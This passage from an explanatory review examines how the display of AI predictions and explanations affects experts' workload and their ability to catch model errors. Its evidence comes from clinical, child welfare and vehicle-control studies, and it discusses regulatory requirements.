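
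| Format | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Workload score | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 6.87 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 8.35 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 7.34 | 3 |
| Text with key phrases highlighted | 96.4% | 92 s | 7.92 | 8 |

Doctors took at least 12 seconds longer with the flowchart than with any other format and found it the most demanding. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but the doctors were right so often that a better format could hardly have improved it. Highlighted text was the most popular format but had the second-highest workload. Doctors who chose it said it was familiar and kept the whole clinical context.

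The fastest format also depended on the quality of the AI's advice. When the advice was usually right, doctors took 79 seconds with the decision tree and 85 with the table. When it was wrong more often, they took 107 seconds with the tree and 91 with the table. Perhaps readers can accept advice shown as a tree quickly but take longer to check it, because they have to follow each branch.

### Four ways to measure load

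Researchers cannot observe mental effort directly. They usually rely on one or two of the measures below, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the task felt | Short peaks of effort, and whether the case or the screen caused them |
| Time | How long a decision took | Whether the person was checking carefully or was lost |
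| Eye tracking | Where people looked, and sometimes how wide their pupils were | Whether they understood what they saw; pupils also react to light |
| Second task | How well people do a simple extra job at the same time, as a sign of spare capacity | The extra job adds load of its own, and would be unsafe during real surgery |

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the ratings into a score, often from 0 to 100. In most studies, people complete it once after a block of cases, when they may have forgotten that two of the cases were exhausting.

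Decision time and workload ratings often don't change together. In a study by Chu and colleagues, doctors took an average of 14 seconds longer per patient when the advice was less reliable, but their workload scores did not rise. Property valuers in *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis* also gave similar workload ratings for three ways of working that took different amounts of time.

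Speed is especially easy to misread because a fast decision may come from a clear display or from someone who has stopped reading. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many studies that timed decisions, including one that included a warning that completion time does not measure performance. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside time, and preferably questionnaire results too.

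### A time budget for a screening team

Eiermann and colleagues timed the recorded meetings in Douglas County. Teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each referral, including 3.06 minutes on the family's history, 4.51 on the new report and 2.84 on the initial discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score if the team could see it.

A designer can compare those figures with the time it takes to read a list of factors.

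| Factors on the screen | One second each | Five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| 400 | 6.7 minutes | 33 minutes |

Reading 400 factors at one second each would take more than half the time that the team has for the referral, and more than twice as long as its initial discussion. One second is enough to read "child does not have siblings" but not to consider whether that matters in this case. At five seconds each, considering even ten factors would take almost a third as long as the initial discussion. The recorded meetings covered about five referrals each, so ten factors per referral would add about four minutes to a meeting of roughly an hour.

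The team might recover some of this time, because the factors come partly from the same records that it spends three minutes reviewing, and a short list could lead it to the entry that matters. The time per referral also varies widely around the average, from one minute to 40. Teams settled the quickest cases easily because the family had no history and the allegation was clearly minor. A list of reasons would take just as long to read in those cases as in a complicated one, where the team is more likely to need it.

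### From 400 factors to ten

The first version of the Colorado tool listed all of the model's factors, more than 400 of them. "I only want to see the material risk and protective factors," one participant told Zytek and colleagues. The revised version shows the ten factors with the largest contributions and has a button that opens the full list, which screeners can search by name or filter by category, such as demographics or referral history.

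Many of the omitted factors have a weight of zero in the model, so leaving them out loses no information. But factors that each contribute a little can add up to a lot. Suppose a child's prediction is 15 points above the average. The ten largest contributions add 6 points, and 90 smaller ones add 0.1 each, or 9 in total. The screener sees ten sensible reasons, with no indication that they account for less than half of the difference.

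An "all other factors" line would show the missing 9 points. But suppose that 45 of the small contributions are +0.1 and 45 are −0.1. That line would then read 0, even though the model used all 90 factors. A designer can check for both situations by calculating how much of the model's total activity the list covers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{shown}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} |\phi_i|}$$

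Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of factor *i*, and the vertical bars mean that its sign is ignored. Coverage is 6/15, or 40 per cent, in both versions of the example. The interface could add factors until coverage reached a target, but the list would then be longest in cases where the evidence is spread across the most factors.

Subtotals by category may be a better solution. If twelve factors describe different kinds of past referral and contribute 0.4 points each, none of them appears on a top-ten list whose smallest contribution is 0.5. Together, though, they add 4.8 points, which may be more than any single factor on the list. A line such as "Referral history: +4.8" would take a few seconds to read. The tool already sorts factors into categories, and if the model is a weighted sum, the subtotals are exact. Ten factors is a reasonable default, but there is little evidence for it, because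 Zytek and colleagues did not compare ten with five or twenty, or with subtotals.

Designers can also keep a feature and simplify its chart. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul and colleagues did this for models that represent each feature's effect as a curve. They counted the visual "chunks" a reader must take in, checked the count against reading times, and built models that replaced some curves with simpler lines. In their tests, this could reduce cognitive load without reducing accuracy. The chart still showed what the model did because the model itself had been simplified.

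### When more detail saves effort

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which a fuller display did not take more effort to use. In the study, 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and route conditions such as traffic.

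One group worked from the map and the basic figures. A second group also saw bars showing the system's calculated score for each vehicle on each measure. A third group saw the same bars overlaid with a symbol for each condition in the calculation and the amount it added or subtracted.

| Display | Time for a correct decision | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic figures | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
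| Bars with results | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Bars with results and calculation | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

Students with the fullest display were about four seconds faster than those who saw only the results, and they reported a lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the display's simple symbols. It probably also mattered that the students knew the system made mistakes. Students who could see the calculation could check a bar by noticing that a symbol was missing, while those without it had to do the sum themselves.

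The comparison with the basic figures is less fair because students who saw bars also had to report after each mission whether the system's information was accurate, and they may have spent some of their extra time preparing that answer. The bars improved the students' choices only when the system also recommended a vehicle.

Earlier research had suggested the same. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on displays that reveal what an automated system is doing. About half were military and two were in civil aviation. None was in shipping, although the review mentions autonomous ships as a future use. When people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, these displays generally improved their understanding of the situation and their performance without adding to their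 workload, but the results varied with the task and the display. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, a study of plant operators' work, found that transparency helped in two experiments with automated components but not in a third, where the automation carried out whole procedures.

The type of information matters as well as the amount. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a more transparent display sped up correct decisions and reduced workload, but adding the system's confidence in its advice did not make people use that advice more accurately.

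Among clinicians, workload falls most clearly with tools that gather information for them. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reported less workload with an AI display that spared them from collecting a patient's data by hand. The average fell by about the same amount for junior clinicians (5.8 points out of 100) and senior clinicians (6.0). The researchers say the benefit was particularly pronounced among junior clinicians because only their reduction was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they gained more. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their load at 3.5 out of 6 with an AI report and 3.9 with the usual referral information.

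A tool that gives experts more information without saving them a search may not reduce their workload. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports an average workload of 35.0 with the system and 34.7 without it in simulated emergencies with severely injured patients. Some participants found the system too detailed. All three studies compared a whole tool with no tool, so they cannot show which parts of a display saved or added effort.

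Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, varied the amount of explanation. Twenty-eight radiologists, oncologists and other professionals read breast ultrasound images with an AI diagnosis. The researchers then added probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence. Mental demand did not change significantly at any step. Stress rose a little with each of the fuller displays, but the rise was significant only when the location first appeared.

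Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but in their results mental demand was slightly lower with that display than with the diagnosis alone. All participants saw the displays in the same order, so practice could have hidden an increase in mental demand, and tiredness could have caused some of the stress. The experiment therefore gives little evidence for or against the claim that more detailed displays are harder on experts. Participants spent longer on images when the AI's confidence was below 90 per cent, which seems a good use of their time.

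These results suggest asking, for each proposed addition, what the expert would have to do without it. The controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) watched software direct simulated flights while the screen marked the aircraft it considered relevant. They quickly saw that the software was treating one plane as a concern although it was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". Without the marking, they would have had to work this out from the software's instructions. A ranking of 400 factors across all children does not save a screener any comparable work.

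### Detail on request

A button that shows more detail seems to suit both simple and difficult referrals. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using a similar vehicle task. Students could choose whether to see the system's detailed reasoning in some blocks of missions, while the researchers decided in others.

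Students opened the detail on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although doing so took no noticeable time and did not clutter the screen. About a fifth of the students never opened it. Students tended to open it when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, the missions where they opened it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They opened it on 40 per cent of missions where an error would lose them more money and 37 per cent of the rest, which was not a significant difference.

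Letting participants choose whether to see the detail did not make them more accurate than a fixed display did, with or without the detail. The choice also increased their workload in the first experiment, perhaps because deciding whether to look is a small task in itself. The second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, found no increase.

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments. A permanently detailed display led to faster decisions and lower workload than a sparse one. It helped students accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. The experiments all used a similar game, so the effects could be quite different in size for a nurse or a social worker. Experts may also be better than students at judging when they need more information.

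The students' habits still suggest that any button has a weakness, because people open the detail when a case looks difficult, but a case the model gets wrong can look easy. Anything that could overturn the prediction, such as a missing test result, should therefore be visible from the start. The button is better for material that experts seldom need, such as the 411th factor. An interface could also open the full list automatically when the ten visible factors have low coverage, though designers would have to test whether people then read it.

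The right amount of detail also varies between decisions within the same job. A nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a suggestion about which bed to give a patient needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be mistaken for another lung disease.

### Separate screens for deciding, training and review

Some information is more useful before or after a decision than during it. The screeners suggested keeping the global displays for training and the sandbox for supervisors. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar division, with a timeline that controllers and instructors can replay after an exercise. For each conflict between aircraft, the timeline shows how the software classified the problem, which strategy it picked and how it changed the flight plans. The designers consider this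 detail essential for validating the software and building trust, but an unnecessary burden during routine work. They present no workload measurements to support this judgement.

Moving information into training works only if people remember it. Every caseworker on the Douglas County screening teams took a mandatory three-hour course on the score, which explained that the score did not use the current report. Eiermann and colleagues still found that some caseworkers did not know what the score meant or which records it used. Usually someone in the room could explain it, but a team without such a person would have had to guess. This is another reason to put a fixed sentence beside the score.

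### Showing the prediction after a first judgement

Designers can also reduce how much an expert has to consider at once by delaying the prediction. The Douglas County teams opened the score only after their initial discussion, so they could read the history and the report without a number in mind. Reviewing the score also took little time when it matched their assessment.

By the time a delayed score appears, the team already has a decision to defend, and reopening the discussion takes time needed for the next referral. Grimon and Mills's trial suggests that a score is useful partly because it redirects a team's attention, and a delayed score may come too late to do that. A surgeon facing sudden bleeding has no time to make one judgement without the score and another with it.

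In several experiments, participants examined a case before they saw the AI's advice. Doctors in Chu and colleagues' study had up to 90 seconds with a patient's records before they saw the AI's suggestion, and clinicians in Hur and colleagues' study made a decision before they received advice. But everyone in these studies followed the same order, so the studies cannot show whether it was better than seeing the advice first. A variation worth testing in child welfare is to show the main factors while the team reads the history, and the score only after the discussion. The team could then use the factors to guide its search without the score ending the discussion early.

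### What the law requires users to see

The information the law requires for users could fill a screen. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to interpret its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for over-reliance on it, and disregard its output. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers need to check which date applies to their product.

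In the United States, some clinical decision software is exempt from medical-device regulation. One condition of this exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance, which it revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration recommended a plain-language description of the software's intended patients, its inputs, and how the developers built and tested it. It also recommended pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The 2022 guidance did not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, partly because a professional would not have time to review the basis for the advice.

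Both sets of rules allow some of this information to appear away from the prediction. The EU duty mostly concerns instructions, and the FDA accepts much of the background in the product's labelling. Designers can therefore put each item where people have time to use it.

| Information | Suitable place |
|---|---|
| The prediction, the main reasons, and missing or unusual data in this case | Decision screen |
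| A limit that affects every prediction, such as "does not use today's report" | One fixed line on the decision screen |
| The full list of factors and their contributions | One click away |
| Intended uses, accuracy, test results for different groups, and the data behind the model | Training and documentation, with a link from the screen |

The last row contains most of what the rules require, but it is the part busy people are most likely to skip. A supplier can provide complete instructions in a manual that no one on the screening team opens. An agency could check whether the information has reached users by asking them, a few months later, what the score predicts and what it leaves out.

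## Do explanations help experts catch the model's errors?

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to disregard its output, and to do that well they have to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have used chest X-rays, ultrasound images and photographs of skin to test whether explanations help, and the results are mostly disappointing. The idea is that a doctor who can see why a model suspects melanoma should be able to tell a good reason from a bad one. Some of the best evidence of experts correcting a model comes from a child welfare office where the screen showed no explanations.

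### Why higher accuracy can mean fewer errors caught

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. An expert who does neither is relying on the model appropriately.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An expert then accepts or reverses each answer, so she is correct whenever she reverses a wrong one.

| Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | Right predictions kept | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
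|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| 90% | 90% | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| 90% | 40% | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

In general,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where *p* is the share of predictions that are right, *a* is the share of right predictions that the expert accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong predictions that she accepts.

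Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises an expert's acceptance of its predictions from 70 to 90 per cent, whether they are right or wrong. Her accuracy rises from 62 to 74 per cent, which most studies would report as a success. But she now rejects only 2 of the model's 20 errors, down from 6, and her accuracy improves only because she has become more compliant with a model that is usually right. If she instead accepts 90 per cent of right predictions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, her accuracy is 84 per cent, which is better than the model alone. She can outperform the model only if she catches more errors than she rejects right predictions, here 12 against 8.

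A study therefore has to report *a* and *b* separately, because neither overall accuracy nor the weight of advice that Hur and colleagues measured distinguishes the two effects. A study also needs about 350 wrong predictions in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in *b* from 40 to 30 per cent. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, each group has to make nearly 1,800 decisions.

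Few studies come close to answering this question. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came as a brief answer, but that comparison rests on only 92 and 120 decisions. The result is compatible with the reasoning reducing over-reliance by ten percentage points or increasing it by more than ten.

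### Biased models and chest X-rays

In an influential early trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone over a certain age. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites the main result, that clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased predictions.

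Some of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model most. The map could highlight areas with no bearing on the disease, which should have revealed the bias. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between this fall and the one without heat maps could easily be due to chance.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with AI advice. One kind marked the important area on the patient's own X-ray, and the other showed similar X-rays from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 per cent of the time with the marked area and 85.3 per cent with the similar X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6 per cent of the time with the marked area and 26.1 per cent with the similar X-rays,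 so marking the area did not protect them against bad advice.

Explanations did help the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), who were more accurate when they saw explanations with the predictions than when they saw predictions alone (p = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's own reasoning, which may have made them easier to check. However, the gain could have come from catching more of the model's errors or from accepting more of its correct predictions.

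### Ten clinicians and a model that knew better

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* measured reliance more carefully than most studies. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They worked through 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They had no help in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both its estimate and an explanation in the third. Clinicians became less comfortable with machine learning after trying it.

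The model compares parts of a new image with "prototypes", which are parts of its training images. The explanation showed the matching parts and a heat map, on the principle that "this looks like that".

| Who made the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
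| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate helped the sonographers a great deal, but the further gain of 1.4 days with the explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.6). The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye.

An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so the researchers defined appropriate reliance by whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided estimate. Suppose a pregnancy is at 20 weeks and a sonographer first estimates 24. If the model estimates 21 and she changes her estimate to 22, her reliance is appropriate, but if she stays at 24, she is under-relying. If the model estimates 26 and she changes hers to 25, she is over-relying. The definition is sensible, but it gives a one-day change the same weight as a three-week change.

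By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8 per cent of estimates when they saw only the prediction and 69.2 per cent when they also saw the explanation, again not a significant difference. With the explanations, they relied on the model too little about twice as often as they relied on it too much, and on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

The averages don't show how much individual clinicians differed. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations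 "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

When a model is better than its users, we would expect them to do better by agreeing with it more and worse by agreeing with it less. Both happened here, and neither required the clinician to become any better at recognising which estimates were wrong.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so they seem to have had some sense of whether they were benefiting. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use such information to decide who should see the explanations. Everyone saw the explanations last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

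### Why doctors and the public diverged

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. According to HospiMedica's report on the study, clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. The study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The researchers tested four displays. One showed the model's prediction and its confidence in that prediction. The other three each added a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Each participant saw one kind of display and judged 12 photographs.

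In the first part, 623 members of the public decided whether a mark on the skin was melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table gives the change in percentage points, split by whether the model was right.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
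| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a display helped when the model was right, the more it hurt when the model was wrong, as one would expect if people were simply following the model more often. Most of the differences between neighbouring rows of the table could be due to chance, but when the model was wrong, the written explanation hurt more than the plain prediction by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.035).

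Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other models, the explanation would raise average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. This model was right 83 per cent of the time, so the written explanation produced the largest average gain. A company that chose its display by average accuracy would therefore have picked the written explanation, even though people using it did worst when the model was wrong.

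In the second part, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. This was much harder, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The model was right in about 79 per cent of cases. AI advice raised the physicians' accuracy by an average of 21.5 percentage points, with a gain of 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published version. The difference between the two gains is not statistically significant, so we can't yet conclude that explanations made these doctors less accurate.

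When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians, since doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know. That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it here, because a doctor who is wrong nine times out of ten without help has little accuracy to lose. If she drops her own wrong diagnosis for the model's, she has been misled, but her score stays at zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong answer would have been a better test.

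A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task provides stronger evidence. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so expertise seems to make people more selective, or at least more cautious.

The researchers also labelled participants "deferential" if they were never correct when the model was wrong, and found that these people had been less accurate before they saw any advice. This result follows partly from the definition, because someone who ignores the AI but is bad at the task will also get those photographs wrong and count as deferential.

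For the physicians, under-reliance was probably the bigger problem. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 79 per cent. So in at least 46 of every 100 cases, the model was right and the physician's first choice was wrong. When any of a physician's three diagnoses counted, accuracy rose to about 60 per cent, which suggests that many physicians listed the model's answer below their own.

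The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). A doctor who knows she may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, though the experiment allowed neither.

These results partly confirm and partly revise the earlier X-ray research. Explanations can make people follow right and wrong advice alike, most clearly when they know little about the subject. Experts' responses vary more. They may ignore an explanation or distrust a good model because of it, and averaging across experts can hide both responses.

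### How call workers corrected faulty scores

Allegheny County introduced its child welfare screening tool in August 2016 and later discovered that live database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Parts of a family's history could therefore be missing from the calculation, and some of the scores shown to call workers were wrong. No ethics committee would allow researchers to show workers false scores for real children, but here it had happened by accident. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

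Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. At the time, a high enough score for the risk of removal gave a referral a "mandatory screen-in" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. They screened in 66 per cent of all referrals with this label, but only 57 per cent of those that had it because of the fault.

The pattern was clearer when the fault had made a score too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since after the investigation the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

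The workers may not have realised that anything was wrong with the scores. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. Someone who used only these sources would also have screened in more of the underestimated cases. But the workers did not ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58 per cent of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71 per cent afterwards. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

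They also corrected for the fault unevenly. When it had made a score too high, they were noticeably more sceptical only at the top of the scale. They still screened in more than half of the referrals falsely labelled mandatory, though some of those families may have been just below the cut-off and worth investigating anyway.

The tool showed only a score, without reasons or input values. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could help or harm. If the tool had listed its inputs, a worker might have seen "no past referrals" next to a file that contained four, and reported the error. Or she might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. The outcome probably depends on whether she still has time to read the records herself and is in the habit of doing so. These workers had learned to screen cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether later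 recruits would do as well.

### Three reasons people miss the error

People may take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, without examining what the explanation contains. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in Xu and colleagues' study for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right but its explanation was poor, members of the public benefited 11.7 points more from a written explanation than from a heat map. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

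Checking also takes effort, and it catches fewer errors as models improve. Suppose reading the reasons takes a minute per case and lets an expert catch a quarter of the model's errors. If the model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, she catches five errors in 100 minutes. If it is wrong in only four, she catches one in the same time. An expert who stops reading the reasons after a few weeks of good predictions may be using her time reasonably, although the agency still relies on her to check.

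In the ultrasound study, clinicians spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image with the prediction alone and 19.6 seconds with the explanation added. Two extra seconds are hardly enough to compare several pairs of image parts. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar format took too much mental effort, though they did not measure this. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

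Finally, the explanation may contain nothing that reveals the error. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model then wrote reasons for this prediction, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Such asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and the mole was irregular. A reader without medical training could check the sentence against the photograph, find it roughly true, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

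The similar images had a related flaw. They all had the same label as the prediction, so when the model wrongly predicted melanoma, people saw only melanomas. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images may suit the public better than written explanations because they encourage active comparison, but people cannot compare two diagnoses when they see examples of only one.

What a display can reveal depends on why the model is wrong.

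| Cause of the error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A database fault turns four past referrals into none | The input's value, if the expert also sees the record |
| Missing information | The model does not use today's report | A fixed note on what the model leaves out |
| Doubtful pattern | Missing birth dates lower a child's score | The contribution of that feature |
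| Misleading appearance | A harmless mole looks like melanoma | Similar images of both conditions, or another test |
| Chance | The authorities remove a child whose risk really was low | Nothing on the screen |

A list of feature contributions helps experts catch errors caused by wrong inputs or doubtful patterns, provided they know the case well. It does little to reveal errors with other causes. This may partly explain why the results of image studies are so discouraging. A heat map shows which area of the image influenced the model, but a wrong diagnosis often comes from misinterpreting the right area.

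### Asking for a first judgement, and showing both sides

If people defer to an answer they have already seen, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own before showing them the model's prediction. This delay is meant to protect the expert's independent judgement, though designers can also delay a prediction to save effort.

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Half of their participants diagnosed each photograph before and after seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, for the public and for physicians.

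The case for having people judge before they see the model's advice rests on what happened when the model was wrong. Among the public, the share of "deferential" people was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, though not statistically significantly so. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "clear evidence" for asking the human first. They divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is three or four people. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions.

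There is also evidence for showing the prediction first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible. An expert who has already decided may be slower to accept any advice, so both *a* and *b* fall, and whether this helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Asking for a first judgement is most attractive where the expert has information that the model lacks, as a screening team does. It also records what she thought before she saw the prediction, which is needed to tell whether the prediction changed her mind.

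Another proposal is to show evidence for and against a prediction. The closest test among these studies is the list of five diagnoses, which made the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study more likely to follow wrong advice. However, each justification on the list supported only its own diagnosis, so the radiologists saw no arguments against the top diagnosis.

A fairer test would show experts the strongest evidence against the prediction alongside it, such as a symptom that the suggested disease does not explain. For skin photographs, it could show the most similar melanomas beside the most similar harmless moles. The Colorado tool's lists of risk and protective factors already take this approach, but nobody has measured whether they help screeners reject wrong scores.

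Xu and colleagues also suggest giving clinicians a brief reason in routine cases and more evidence when their first diagnosis differs from the model's. Clinicians would then spend more time reading about the cases where they disagree with the model. This would not help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, because nothing would prompt the clinician to look again.

### When the model is more accurate than the expert

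All these remedies assume that an attentive expert can improve on the model, which is becoming doubtful in some fields. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and physicians 47 per cent.

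凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who usually handle such hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Even with these limits, the gap is wide enough to change what a generalist can contribute by checking the model's answers.

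With a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. With a diagnosis, the doctor also has to find the right answer herself. Suppose she can do so in 36 per cent of the cases that the system gets wrong, which is probably generous, since those cases are likely to be the hardest. If she caught every error and never rejected a right diagnosis, the pair would reach

$$83 + 17 \times 0.36 \approx 89 \text{ per cent}$$

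If she rejected 60 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, she would add 3.7 points, but she would lose all of that if she also rejected 4.4 per cent of the right ones, or about one in 23. In the ultrasound study and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, professionals with a better model did worse than the model alone, probably because they lost more by rejecting its right answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

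When a model is more accurate than the doctors using it, an explanation that simply makes them more compliant will raise their accuracy. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it should not then rely on the doctors to catch the model's errors, because doctors who accept nearly all of its output will also accept it when the data feed is broken.

The fault in Allegheny County shows why this matters even when a model is excellent on average. One database error can affect many families at once, and no benchmark would have predicted it. The call workers were useful because they had correct information from another source, so they did not have to weigh hundreds of inputs better than the model. In a benchmark, the doctor and the system can draw on the same case file, so the doctor has no such advantage.

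It may therefore be more productive to ask experts what they know than to ask for a second opinion on every case. The screen could show the few inputs that most affected the prediction and prompt the expert to say whether they are correct, and whether anything important has happened that the model could not have taken into account. A screener could answer that the father moved out last week, or that the three referrals belong to a different family with the same surname.

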